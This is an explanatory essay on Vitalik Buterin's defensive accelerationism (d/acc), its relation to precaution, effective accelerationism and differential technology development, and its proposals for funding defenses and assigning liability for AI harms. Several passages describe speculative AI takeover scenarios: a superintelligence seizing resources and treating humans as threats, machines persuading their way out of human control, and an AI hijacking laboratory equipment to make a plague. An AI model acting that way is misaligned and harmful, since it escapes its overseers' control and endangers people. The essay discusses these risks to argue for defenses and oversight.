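# Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) as a middle position between acceleration and precaution

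## The dispute over speeding up or slowing down technology

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a proposal that people should first build technologies that protect them without concentrating power, and be careful with those that favor attackers. Vitalik Buterin (2023) introduced it in *My techno-optimism* on November 27. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Buterin was joining an existing argument between people who wanted artificial intelligence as fast as possible and people who feared that it could end in human extinction. He took ideas from both sides, and most of his terms were in use before their dispute began.

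### Precaution

Taking a precautionary view of a technology means holding it back until there is good evidence that it is safe enough. The best-known official wording is milder. It comes from the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. According to GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, a commentary on the text, this was the first time that governments had codified the precautionary approach globally.

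Under the principle, for example, officials who suspect that an industrial chemical is destroying the ozone layer may not put off an affordable restriction merely because the chemistry is unsettled. They may still decide that the restriction costs too much, or that the damage would be neither serious nor permanent. The wording does not require them to ban whatever they cannot prove safe.

Stronger versions of precaution put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology. Drug companies, for example, must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they may sell it. A similar rule for AI would require developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, or even before training it. The strictest versions would stop a technology if it had any plausible route to catastrophe, until its makers ruled that route out, which is impossible for most new technologies. Critics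 answer that delay also harms people, such as patients who die while a good drug is in trials. Defenders reply that extinction, unlike a mistaken policy of delay, can't be reversed. Much of the dispute over AI concerns these stronger versions, and little of it can be resolved by appealing to the Rio wording.

### Acceleration

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known case for the opposite view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on October 16, 2023. He argued that economies grow through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concluded that only technology can keep growth going forever. In his account, markets turn inventions into cheaper goods, people spend what they save on new things, and that demand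 pays for more invention. He called this loop the "techno-capital machine", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Land, and defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" to keep it going. He also thought the process mainly benefits the public, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors capture only about 2% of the value they create.

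Andreessen expected AI to prevent deaths from causes including car crashes and pandemics. He argued that any slowing of AI would therefore lead to preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". His list of enemies included "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), "tech ethics" and the Precautionary Principle. He wrote that the principle would have prevented nearly all progress since people first harnessed fire, and he blamed it for the failure to build nuclear power on a large scale.

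The objection that precaution would have ruled out fire fails against the Rio wording, since cost-effective measures against serious damage would hardly have done so. It is a serious objection to a rule that inventors must prove safety first, because nobody could have certified fire as safe. Andreessen did not offer a way to rank technologies by danger. He believed that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates, and that view leaves little reason to ask which technology should come first.

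Andreessen put two pseudonymous social media accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, first among his "patron saints." Their owners were among the founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technological progress, including AI, to go as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its public introduction to a tweet by Beff Jezos in May 2022. The name was partly a joke about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of whose members worry about AI. "We decided to troll them a bit," Jezos recalled in an online conversation, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

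Soon after the joke, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out a theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argued from thermodynamics and evolution that markets adapt to new technology better than any planner could. They went further than Andreessen, who insisted that the machine works for humans, by declaring no particular allegiance to biology as the carrier of intelligence. Andreessen and Garry Tan, another prominent Silicon Valley investor, nevertheless added "e/acc" to their social media profiles during 2023. That December, Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

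### The crisis at OpenAI

A month after the manifesto, the two sides had a real event to argue about. On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave hardly any detail. The board had unusual powers because OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, and the nonprofit's directors still governed the business that had grown up under it. In practice, they could not enforce the dismissal. According to the University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, more than 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to quit. Altman returned after five days.

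Because the board explained so little, outsiders offered their own explanations. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* described a split between "doomers", who fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and "boomers", who play down that fear and stress how much AI could speed up progress. The Edinburgh article used the same labels but called the division overly simplistic.

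Later evidence favors the skeptics, at least about the cause of the firing. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary of its findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. A committee of OpenAI's own board commissioned the review, which might be a reason to discount it, but Helen Toner, one of the directors on the other side of the dispute, gave a compatible account at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. CBS News reported that she testified there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behavior that involved Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight.

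The crisis hardened opinions about whether AI should go faster or slower, though it was not a clean test of that question. Accelerationists could point to a handful of directors who had nearly wrecked a leading company over a weekend, while people worried about AI could conclude that a board meant to restrain a laboratory had no real power to do so. Buterin objected that the structure, though well intentioned, had put key decisions in the hands of a few unaccountable people acting on secret information. Jeff John Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, quoted him as saying the arrangement looked like "an abject failure".

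### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* had already described an alternative to both "faster" and "wait", called differential technological development. Bostrom argued that if a technology promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big factories, some state or company will probably build it even if others agree to a ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. Even when people cannot prevent a technology, they can often influence how quickly it arrives and which technologies arrive before it. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that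 meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors early and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. He observes that people are better off with locks on their houses, even though locks will not stop a determined burglar. Public opposition also seems to have stopped or long delayed some nuclear technologies without an outright ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

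A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether a weapon or the defense against it arrives first. Suppose that in 2030 a new weapon is ten years away and an adequate defense is eighteen years away. People will be exposed from 2040 to 2048. If all research goes twice as fast, the weapon arrives in 2035 and the defense in 2039, which halves the period of exposure but brings it forward. If all research goes half as fast, the exposure starts in 2050 and lasts sixteen years. Neither change puts the defense first, but delaying the weapon by five years and speeding up the defense by four would, because the defense would arrive in 2044 and the weapon in 2045. This is a problem for both general acceleration and general slowdown, though a slowdown leaves more time to prepare in other ways.

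In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg saw no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. He argued that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed European contact with the Americas.

Sandberg was also one of the researchers who turned Bostrom's remark into a policy proposal. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, asked governments, philanthropists and companies to look at a whole portfolio of technologies and at how each affects the risks of the others. They described several ways of acting on the timing:

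- Delay the risky technology. Sandberg's chapter has the example of blinding laser weapons, which states prohibited by a protocol of 1995, before anyone had used them in battle. Few states seem to have wanted the weapons much, which made restraint cheap, and some have since developed lasers that dazzle instead.
- Advance a technology that makes the risky one safer, or that protects people from it. Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at a power plant changes what the plant does to the climate. A vaccine leaves the virus as it was and protects the person.
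- Substitute something less dangerous, so that people stop wanting the original. Petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary, and low-emission energy is now doing the same to some fossil fuels.

All of this assumes that someone can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible. They called the approach a "principle" of responsible innovation when they first posted *Differential technology development* (2022), but in the December 2023 revision they more modestly called it a "consideration", one among others.

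It is hard to foresee which technologies will be protective. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking, among the technologies worth having early, because it could help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would class it as protective.

### The balance between attack and defense

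Whether a new technology makes people safer depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend, given the technology of the time. A field is offense-dominant when attacking is much cheaper or easier than defending. An invention that helps both sides equally does not change the balance. Bostrom treated such inventions as neutral for security, except those that strengthen responsible countries against their enemies.

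The oldest deliberate attempt to shift the balance toward defense may be Chinese. During the Warring States period, more than two thousand years ago, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors. They also developed methods of defensive warfare and taught them to threatened cities. Sandberg describes their aim as making aggressive war impractical. A city that can hold its walls forces an attacker to bring a larger army and feed it for longer, until conquest is no longer worthwhile, though the advantage lasts only until someone builds a better siege engine.

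Few fields favor the defender as heavily as encryption, which scrambles data so that only the holder of a secret key can read it. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try keys one after another. Each binary digit added to the key doubles the number of possible keys but adds almost no work for the user. A key of 128 binary digits has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A machine testing a trillion keys a second would need roughly 10<sup>19</sup> years to try them all, around a billion times the age of the universe. The defender loses this advantage if someone finds a flaw in the underlying mathematics.

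Encryption is also dual-use, because it protects a criminal's messages as well as a bank's. The US government tried to limit its spread in the 1990s, partly for that reason. Officials saw encryption as a danger to the public, while many programmers thought it protected people. The effort largely failed because code crosses borders easily.

### Buterin's question

Buterin comes from the world of those programmers. He created Ethereum at 19. It is now the second most valuable blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together without a central operator. By 2023, as Roberts noted, people also read him for his writing on technology and society. *My techno-optimism*, about 10,000 words long, came out six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto and ten days after Altman's dismissal. Buterin thanked Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence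 Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, among others, for their comments.

Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has done far more good than harm, and that even a ten-year delay can be extremely damaging. But he disagreed about direction, writing that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that the pursuit of profit will not automatically lead to the more reliable ones. He illustrated the disagreement with three pictures. The anti-technology picture has safety behind and dystopia ahead. The accelerationist picture has danger behind and utopia ahead. His own also has danger behind, but the road ahead splits into several paths, some good and some bad.

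That November he also asked his social media followers whether they would rather see one party monopolize a technology too dangerous for general use or have everyone wait ten years for it. They chose the delay by overwhelming margins on all three platforms, whichever monopolist he named. People who follow the founder of Ethereum don't represent the public, and they probably distrust monopolies more than most. But they also have little fondness for regulators, and still preferred a delay.

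Buterin's answer does not fit obviously into either established camp. For accelerationists who believe that any slowing of AI causes deaths, choosing which parts to slow only determines who dies. Under a precautionary rule that developers must prove safety before going ahead, the prospect of another technology offering protection later does little to justify proceeding. Buterin's position therefore depends on a distinction that both camps have reasons to doubt, and it raises the difficult question of whether one can oppose particular dangers without opposing progress.

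## The case for accelerating defensive technology

Buterin starts by agreeing with Andreessen about the benefits of technological progress. His 2023 essay includes a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips. Better food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure outweighed all of them, in poor countries as well as rich ones. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he made the same point about Germany, which he said was a better place to live in 1955 than in 1930. He also blames opponents of growth for causing harm, since fears of overpopulation helped inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India. He is uneasy about slowing down even one industry because industries depend on one another.

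The chart is good evidence about technology as a whole but weaker evidence about any single technology. It can't settle much about the risk of extinction, because people can only draw such a chart if humanity has survived.

Buterin next argues that people had to choose the good outcomes. In his environmental examples, later technology helped fix problems that earlier technology had caused, but only because people set out to fix them. London's air was even dirtier in the late nineteenth century than in 1952, the year of the Great Smog. In China, he saw heavy smog in 2014 and mostly clear skies by 2020. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals destroying it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

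Profit alone would not have been enough, because a factory owner who installs a filter pays the whole cost and gets a tiny share of the cleaner air. An accelerationist could correctly reply that competition among manufacturers did much to make solar panels cheap. In the ozone case, governments restricted a harmful technology as well as encouraging substitutes, so the example goes further than Buterin's 2023 argument, in which he said far more about encouragement than about restriction.

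Buterin then argues that AI needs more care than other inventions. People who call it "just another technology" compare it with the printing press, the airplane or contraception, all of which had opponents who turned out to be wrong. He compares it with humans overtaking the other apes, or with the origin of multicellular life, because AI may become a new kind of mind that is more capable than ours. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, so a superintelligent AI might take what people need and treat them as a threat, whatever its goal. He calls this speculative. In 2023 he put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at around 10%, and when he spoke to Wiblin he put it at 8 or 9%.

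Buterin wants to avoid three bad futures: extinction, a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow because machines do the spying and the fighting, and comfortable irrelevance for humans. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligence that they would want, they mostly chose Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines called Minds run a rich civilization. He thinks the humans in those books are pets. He also doesn't expect humans to stay in command of superintelligent machines, as they do in *Star Trek*. He suggests that the machines could probably talk their way out of human control, much as an adult who was legally the slave of an eight-year-old could probably persuade the child to sign a release.

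If AI is only another tool, the life-expectancy chart applies to it too, and the case for special caution mostly disappears. The case for vaccines and secure software doesn't depend on whether AI is only another tool. Buterin says d/acc would be worth pursuing even if the fears about AI proved largely unfounded.

### Defense and free government

Finally, Buterin argues that the balance between attack and defense shapes politics. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest rules everyone else. A small community can run its own affairs when defense is easy, because nobody can easily force it to stop.

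Buterin's main example is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons, settles major questions by referendum, and has a president whom many locals can't name. He credits its mountains with helping it survive, including when Nazi power surrounded it during the Second World War. Another example is Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where people long lived beyond the reach of lowland states, as James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. The Eurasian steppe is the opposite case, because mounted armies could move freely across the open grassland and people had to conquer or be conquered. Buterin adds the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between sea powers, which tend toward trade and openness, and land powers, which do not.

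He picked these cases because they fit, so they can't show how often the pattern holds. Afghanistan is mountainous too, and has worn down several invaders without becoming liberal. Japan's rulers used the sea to keep most foreigners out for two centuries. The sea protected Britain, which was freer at home than most of its rivals, but the British navy also helped conquer a large part of the world. The Alps had no bearing on Swiss women's exclusion from voting in federal elections, which lasted until 1971.

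The cases support a narrower claim, that a free community lasts longer if it is too hard to conquer. They don't show how free government arises. Scott's history of Zomia also stops at around 1950, when roads, aircraft and modern communications let lowland states into hills that had kept them out for centuries. And a conqueror can buy or copy most defensive technology, which he can't do with mountains.

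Defensive technology strengthens whoever holds it, which is why Buterin has to ask for decentralization separately. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he wrote that he wanted defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles were clearly defensive, but they protected a lord from the peasants he taxed as well as from his king.

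His better evidence comes from the internet, where one can trace how weak defense drove people toward a few gatekeepers within a couple of decades. Email began as a system in which anyone could run a server. Because the defenses against spam were poor, large providers came to distrust mail from strangers, and it is now very hard to run a small server or start a new service. For similar reasons, some websites require visitors to log in, or block people who hide their location.

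A smaller episode persuaded Buterin that groups without a central authority are bad at punishment. In Gitcoin Grants, many small donations determine how a larger fund is divided among projects that benefit the Ethereum community. Some of the top earners in the fourth round were Twitter personalities whom part of the community considered harmful. Buterin proposed letting people pay to take money away from a project in the fifth round, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that a free society does better when it has less to punish. If vaccines arrive quickly, nobody has to hunt down people who spread a disease. If users can block whatever they don't want to see, they have less reason to fight over censorship. This argument relies much less on geography than the other and is probably stronger.

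### The four fields

Buterin calls d/acc a "re-branding" of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He applies it to two physical fields, which he separates by scale, and two fields concerning computers and information, which he separates by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is.

For large-scale physical defense, Buterin is less interested in missile shields than in infrastructure that keeps working when everything around it fails. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so a village that produces its own power and food has a kind of defense that is hard to turn into a weapon. His model is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion, though a single company runs it and he favors decentralization. He is wary of weapons even when he supports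 the side using them. He admired how cheaply Ukraine had destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without a navy of its own, but he told 80,000 Hours that someone who starts working on military technology because of Ukraine can't know which war will come next.

Small-scale physical defense means protection against disease. Buterin asked Wiblin to imagine a plague that kills 45% of the people it infects and spreads from each patient to 18 others. Wastewater tests and scans of social media would catch it early. Filters and ultraviolet lamps would clear the virus from a room in about a minute instead of an hour, which he thought might cut the number of people each patient infects to nine or fewer. In the 2023 essay, he wanted vaccines that people could make locally and take as a nasal spray within a month of the outbreak.

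Arithmetic shows why he wants several layers. An outbreak shrinks only when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If each patient would otherwise infect 18 people, transmission must fall by 94%, and if each would infect nine, it must still fall by 89%. In 2025 Buterin described a milder outbreak, set in 2042, in which 60% of people put on masks when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive, and the disease dies out. Even if those people never caught or spread the virus, each case would still lead to 40% as many new ones as before, so cleaner air would already have to keep the average number of people each patient infects below 2.5. Good ventilation might manage that for many respiratory viruses, but it would fall far short for the plague in the interview.

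Cyber defense deals with attacks that reasonable people agree are attacks. Breaking into a digital wallet is clearly theft, for example, and software can enforce the rule against it without relying on anyone's opinion. One tool Buterin favors is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose a website wants to keep out thousands of fake visitors. A visitor's phone checks the government's signature on a digital passport, computes an identifier for that website, and sends the identifier with a proof that it did both steps correctly. The same passport always produces the same identifier, so nobody can use one passport to pose as many visitors, but the website can't tell whose passport it was. Without such a tool, websites tend to demand people's names or make access harder for everyone from countries they consider suspicious.

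Information defense deals with scams, deepfakes and false news, where people often disagree about who is attacking whom. Some Bitcoin devotees, for example, sincerely call Buterin a scammer. A scam filter relies on someone's opinion of what counts as a scam, which gives that person power over everyone who uses the filter. Buterin therefore prefers tools that draw on many people who don't usually agree, such as prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, and Community Notes on X, which favors corrections that users across the political spectrum rate as helpful. Wallet software that warns users about suspicious websites falls between information defense and cyber defense.

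The rule helps a designer tell when a purely technical solution might work. But it depends on people's opinions, and these can differ even in the field that Buterin treats as easy. When the police break into a suspect's phone, some people consider it a lawful search and others an attack. Officials and programmers argued about much the same thing in the encryption dispute of the 1990s, and anyone who builds unbreakable encryption has taken a side in that argument.

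Some of the tools Buterin recommends don't defend anyone. Pol.is, for instance, helps groups that disagree about most things find points of agreement. He admits he could "be justifiably accused of shoehorning" for including such tools.

### Dropping one element at a time

By January 2025 Buterin was presenting d/acc as a combined commitment to decentralization, defense and acceleration. In *d/acc: one year later* he argued for the combination by describing what would go wrong if any one of the three were missing.

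- Without the preference for defense, d/acc turns into a decentralized e/acc. Many people hold powerful tools and attack is easy, so there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and then never gives up power. Spreading the tools around also does little for humans if AIs become stronger than all of them.
- Without decentralization, the authority that people trust to keep them safe may itself be the danger. Buterin's example is Covid. Research that several governments funded may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and coercive rules produced a political backlash.
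- Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth and have to rely on everyone's restraint, and whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants that restraint has worked in some places, including the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but he thinks that it can't work forever.

The evidence behind these warnings is uneven. Nobody has established that Covid came from a laboratory, and Buterin says only that it may have. He may well be right that restraint won't last "forever", but it can be useful without lasting that long. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and half a century of partial restraint would greatly help anyone who needed time to build defenses.

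A larger gap is that the exercise gives reasons for wanting all three commitments but does not show that people can always have them all. If the only adequate defense against some future weapon required a powerful central authority, people would have to give up one of the commitments, and Buterin offers no general rule for choosing which.

### Merging with the machines

In 2023, Buterin conceded that better vaccines and safer software would not settle what happens once machines think far better than people do. He distrusted both usual answers, a single global AI project and a balance of power among many AIs, and proposed a path on which humans become part of the superintelligence.

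Buterin would start with software in which a person and an AI pass a draft back and forth, whereas most image generators take one instruction and do the rest alone. When he makes pictures for his own essays, he often goes through 20 rounds of corrections. The Open Agency Architecture, a proposed design for AI systems, similarly splits planning, acting and interpreting information into separate components, with human feedback between them. People who give feedback at every step have less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI, and their involvement might also make the AI less likely to do something nobody wanted.

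After that, the connection would become closer, first through devices that track the eyes or read electrical signals from the muscles, and then through brain-computer interfaces, which could shorten the exchange between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological enhancement of the brain might come next. Eventually, people might upload their minds to computers, and their physical safety would depend on keeping backups. Buterin admits that the later stages "get weird". He also sees danger in hardware that can read and write to people's minds, so he wants open-source developers to lead the field.

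Buterin believes that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government watches every small group with a few processors. He thinks no team of people typing at keyboards could compete with a mind that works a thousand times faster, so if superintelligence is coming, he would rather it include humans.

Wiblin doubted this for two reasons. Dangerous AI might arrive in five or ten years, long before brain-computer interfaces are good enough. Even if a human-AI hybrid arrived in time, it might be no use, because the human might only slow the AI down, as a bird would slow down an airplane built around it. The competition that forces companies and countries to adopt AI would also push them to remove the human from the hybrid.

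Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, while success in human affairs depends on politics, persuasion and deception, which people have evolved to be good at. He added that engineers already build AI around humans, in a sense, by training it on huge amounts of human writing and video. This is a good reason to think that human culture contains something valuable, but a much weaker reason to think that living people will keep adding anything once a machine has learned from that record. Buterin partly conceded this, agreeing that competition might in the long run favor less and less conscious minds.

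Buterin's plan has a practical attraction even if no one is ever uploaded, because it aims to give AI developers profitable things to build. He thinks the safety movement mostly tells them to stop, while e/acc tells them they are already heroes. Companies in a large brain-computer industry would also have commercial reasons to argue against AI that works apart from people. All this would help little if superintelligence is only a few years away, and for that case he later proposed legal liability and a temporary cut in computing power.

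In 2025 Vitalik Buterin admitted that his plan for superintelligence had seemed disconnected from the rest of d/acc. To connect them, he added a "survive" to "thrive" axis to his chart of d/acc fields and argued that the same research often serves both goals. Solar panels and batteries help an economy grow, and they also keep a town running when the grid fails. Cheap scanners that can help treat tiny blood clots might also help connect brains to computers. If lingering viruses contribute to Alzheimer's disease as well as Long Covid, as some research suggests, work on pandemics could also help with aging. Unlike a list of defenses, the new axis gives people something to hope for. It also makes the d/acc label much easier to claim, since most useful technologies help people survive or thrive.

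### What people have built in its name

The largest effort began by accident, before the name d/acc existed. During the cryptocurrency bubble of 2021, the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, sent Buterin a large share of the coins. He destroyed some and gave much of the rest to CryptoRelief, a group responding to India's Covid emergency. He expected the group to get at most $25 million for them before the price collapsed, but it got about $470 million. CryptoRelief spent more than half of that on the emergency and on India's medical infrastructure, and another part went to a new organization called Balvi.

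Balvi pays for early, risky work on Covid and other airborne diseases, and requires its projects to be open source. It has funded research on a type of ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, cheap air-quality testers, the vaccine projects RaDVaC and PopVax, rapid molecular tests, masks, and EPIWATCH, which scans public data for signs of epidemics. Few other efforts described as d/acc match all of its commitments as closely.

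In May 2024, Matt Clifford's *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024) announced a London program for founders of defensive companies, run by Entrepreneur First, the startup investor he co-founded. Clifford had helped lead the negotiations for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He wrote that a society can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, or it can "strengthen the shield", and he called better shields "close to a free lunch". Founders would get living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas. Entrepreneur First could then invest $125,000 for 8% of a company, plus another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. Microsoft added up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits.

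Clifford calls the idea def/acc, which keeps the defense and the acceleration but drops the decentralization. His questions for founders included how to preserve human agency and what tools governments would need against terrorists with powerful cyberweapons. Some companies that answered the second question well would fit the version of d/acc that Buterin warned against in 2025, in which protection relies on a strong center. Clifford ran the program that year and now describes it even more broadly, as being for founders whose companies "make a future with powerful AI go well".

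Buterin's own circle has mostly organized meetings. *d/acc Discovery Day*, held in November 2024 at Devcon, the main conference for Ethereum developers, included sessions on pandemic prevention, neurotechnology, physical resilience, public debate and decentralized AI. Buterin gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), and the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado joined him for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024). Buterin was pleased that people from unrelated fields took an interest in each other's work.

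More d/acc days followed in 2025. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, co-hosted the first, according to cryptoevents.global's *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley*. Speakers at d/acc Day in Taipei included Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese ambassador for digital affairs. The program for d/acc Day (2025) in Singapore, on September 30, included a portable detector for airborne germs and a tool against deepfakes, but also an urban farm and an online game. In Buenos Aires that November, d/acc Day (2025) devoted most of its morning to secure hardware and cryptography, and its afternoon included talks on Long Covid, indoor air and regenerative farming. For 2026 there was at least a small *d/acc Salon* ahead of Devcon's meeting in India.

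Talks are easy to give, and some of these projects would surely have existed anyway. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something in Ethereum, perhaps 10% of the response is a change in what people do, and the other 90% is people describing their existing work in his terms. By that measure, Balvi's grants count for more than conferences, because they paid for work that had to be open source, a condition many companies would have refused.

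### Paying for protection

Buterin told Wiblin that one of the two main criticisms he had heard was about who would pay for defensive technology. Investors want profits, and governments think about the next election.

Making money from d/acc is harder than making money from defense in general. A company usually makes money by controlling something, such as a patent, a platform or its customers' data, and Buterin wants as few such points of control as possible. If anyone may copy a vaccine recipe, the people who developed it can't charge much for it, even if it saves many lives. Economists call such a recipe a public good, because it benefits everyone and nobody can easily charge for it. Some of Balvi's grantees run successful open-source businesses, but in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, the leading projects are proprietary. Buterin thinks this reduces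 public trust in them and encourages rivalry between companies and countries.

Vitalik Buterin doesn't want governments alone to decide what to fund, because central planners can abuse their position and tend to plan for present conditions. He has worked instead on ways for large groups to decide. The best known is quadratic funding, the method behind Gitcoin Grants. The organizers add up the square roots of the donations to a project and square the total. The project receives that amount, with a shared pot covering whatever the donations don't. If 100 people give $1 each, the roots add up to 100 and the square is 10,000, so the project gets $9,900 from the pot. If one person gives $100, the root is 10 and the square is 100, so the project gets nothing from the pot. The method rewards projects that many people value. When the pot is too small to cover every project, each one's share shrinks.

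Quadratic funding fails badly if donors collude. Two people who each give $1 billion to a project they secretly own can get their money back and take nearly the whole matching pool. Buterin proposed limiting how much the pool pays out for any pair of donors. Someone with ten fake accounts controls 45 pairs, so with a limit of $5 per pair they could take at most $225, no matter how much they put in.

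Quadratic funding also tends to become a popularity contest, in which apps that people see do well and the obscure software underneath them gets nothing. Buterin has proposed deep funding to address this. People are bad at judging what something is worth to humanity. In one study, they offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000. So jurors in deep funding answer smaller questions, such as which of two software components contributed more to a third, and by how much. Each juror sees only a few of these comparisons. Competing AI models estimate the rest, and the organizers combine the models, weighting them to best match the jurors' answers.

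All of these methods allocate money that someone still has to provide. Balvi's money came from a lucky gift of dog-themed cryptocurrency at the top of a bubble. Buterin guessed that the most basic protections against pandemics would need at most $5 billion from governments, more than ten times what the cryptocurrency raised.

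## How d/acc would slow dangerous AI

In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered little on slowing AI down beyond "vague appeals to not build risky forms of superintelligence". The criticism he found most compelling came from AI safety advocates, who thought strong AI might arrive before the defenses were ready. In response, he wrote that if the danger was high and superintelligence was perhaps five years away, he would support legal liability and, in case that proved too weak, a switch that could turn off most of the world's AI hardware for a year or two.

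Buterin had doubts about AI regulation in general. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety measures from developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million adapting one. Buterin disagreed with the many people who called the bill a threat to open-source AI, because hardly any open models cost that much. He objected that it was too closely fitted to the technology of the day. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, and newer models such as OpenAI's o1 shifted costs from training to working out each answer. He also thought that militaries, which governments usually exempt from safety rules, were the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe.

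### Who should pay for the damage

A liability rule lets people who are harmed sue whoever is responsible. Lawmakers don't have to guess in advance which models will be dangerous, so the rule goes out of date more slowly than a spending threshold. Choosing whom to hold responsible is difficult, and Buterin compared several candidates.

Buterin thinks that liability for users creates the best incentives, because the user decides exactly what to do with an AI. People who have to pay for an AI's mistakes will prefer one that keeps checking with them over one that acts on its own. He calls the first kind "mecha suits for the human mind". Developers would also have less reason to keep their models closed, demand identity documents or lock out whole countries than if they were liable themselves.

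Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, though. Someone with $100,000 might run a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million, but that person's own expected loss is at most $100, so a $1,000 precaution looks like a waste of money. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is rich enough to be worth suing, and that the company will want to sell products that don't get its customers sued. This is a good answer for a bank whose AI leaks its clients' records, but a poor one for an anonymous user who wants help making a pathogen, since that user is not the average customer and isn't worried about lawsuits. Buterin accepts that someone with more money has to be liable too.

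The law could hold the deployer responsible, since the company that offers a model as a service can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, may have no such company, but Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed. The law could also hold the developer responsible, since it decides how to train the model. For developers, Buterin suggests a kind of tax on control, under which people may build things they don't control but must use perhaps 20% of any control they keep for purposes that the law sets. A developer with a dangerous model could then shed some of its duties by publishing the model, after which nobody could recall it. Buterin notes only a "speed-bump", which is that someone would still have to retrain an open model to remove its restrictions.

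His most original proposal is to hold the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over. If an AI hacked a laboratory's computers to make a plague, the laboratory would be liable along with anyone else responsible. Everyone with a networked machine would then have a reason to secure it, and companies selling defenses would find more paying customers, which d/acc badly needs. But the owner is also a victim, and a small clinic can't pay for a catastrophe any more than an ordinary user can. It might also hide a break-in to avoid a lawsuit. A court would have to decide how much protection a clinic should reasonably have had against an attacker better than any human hacker.

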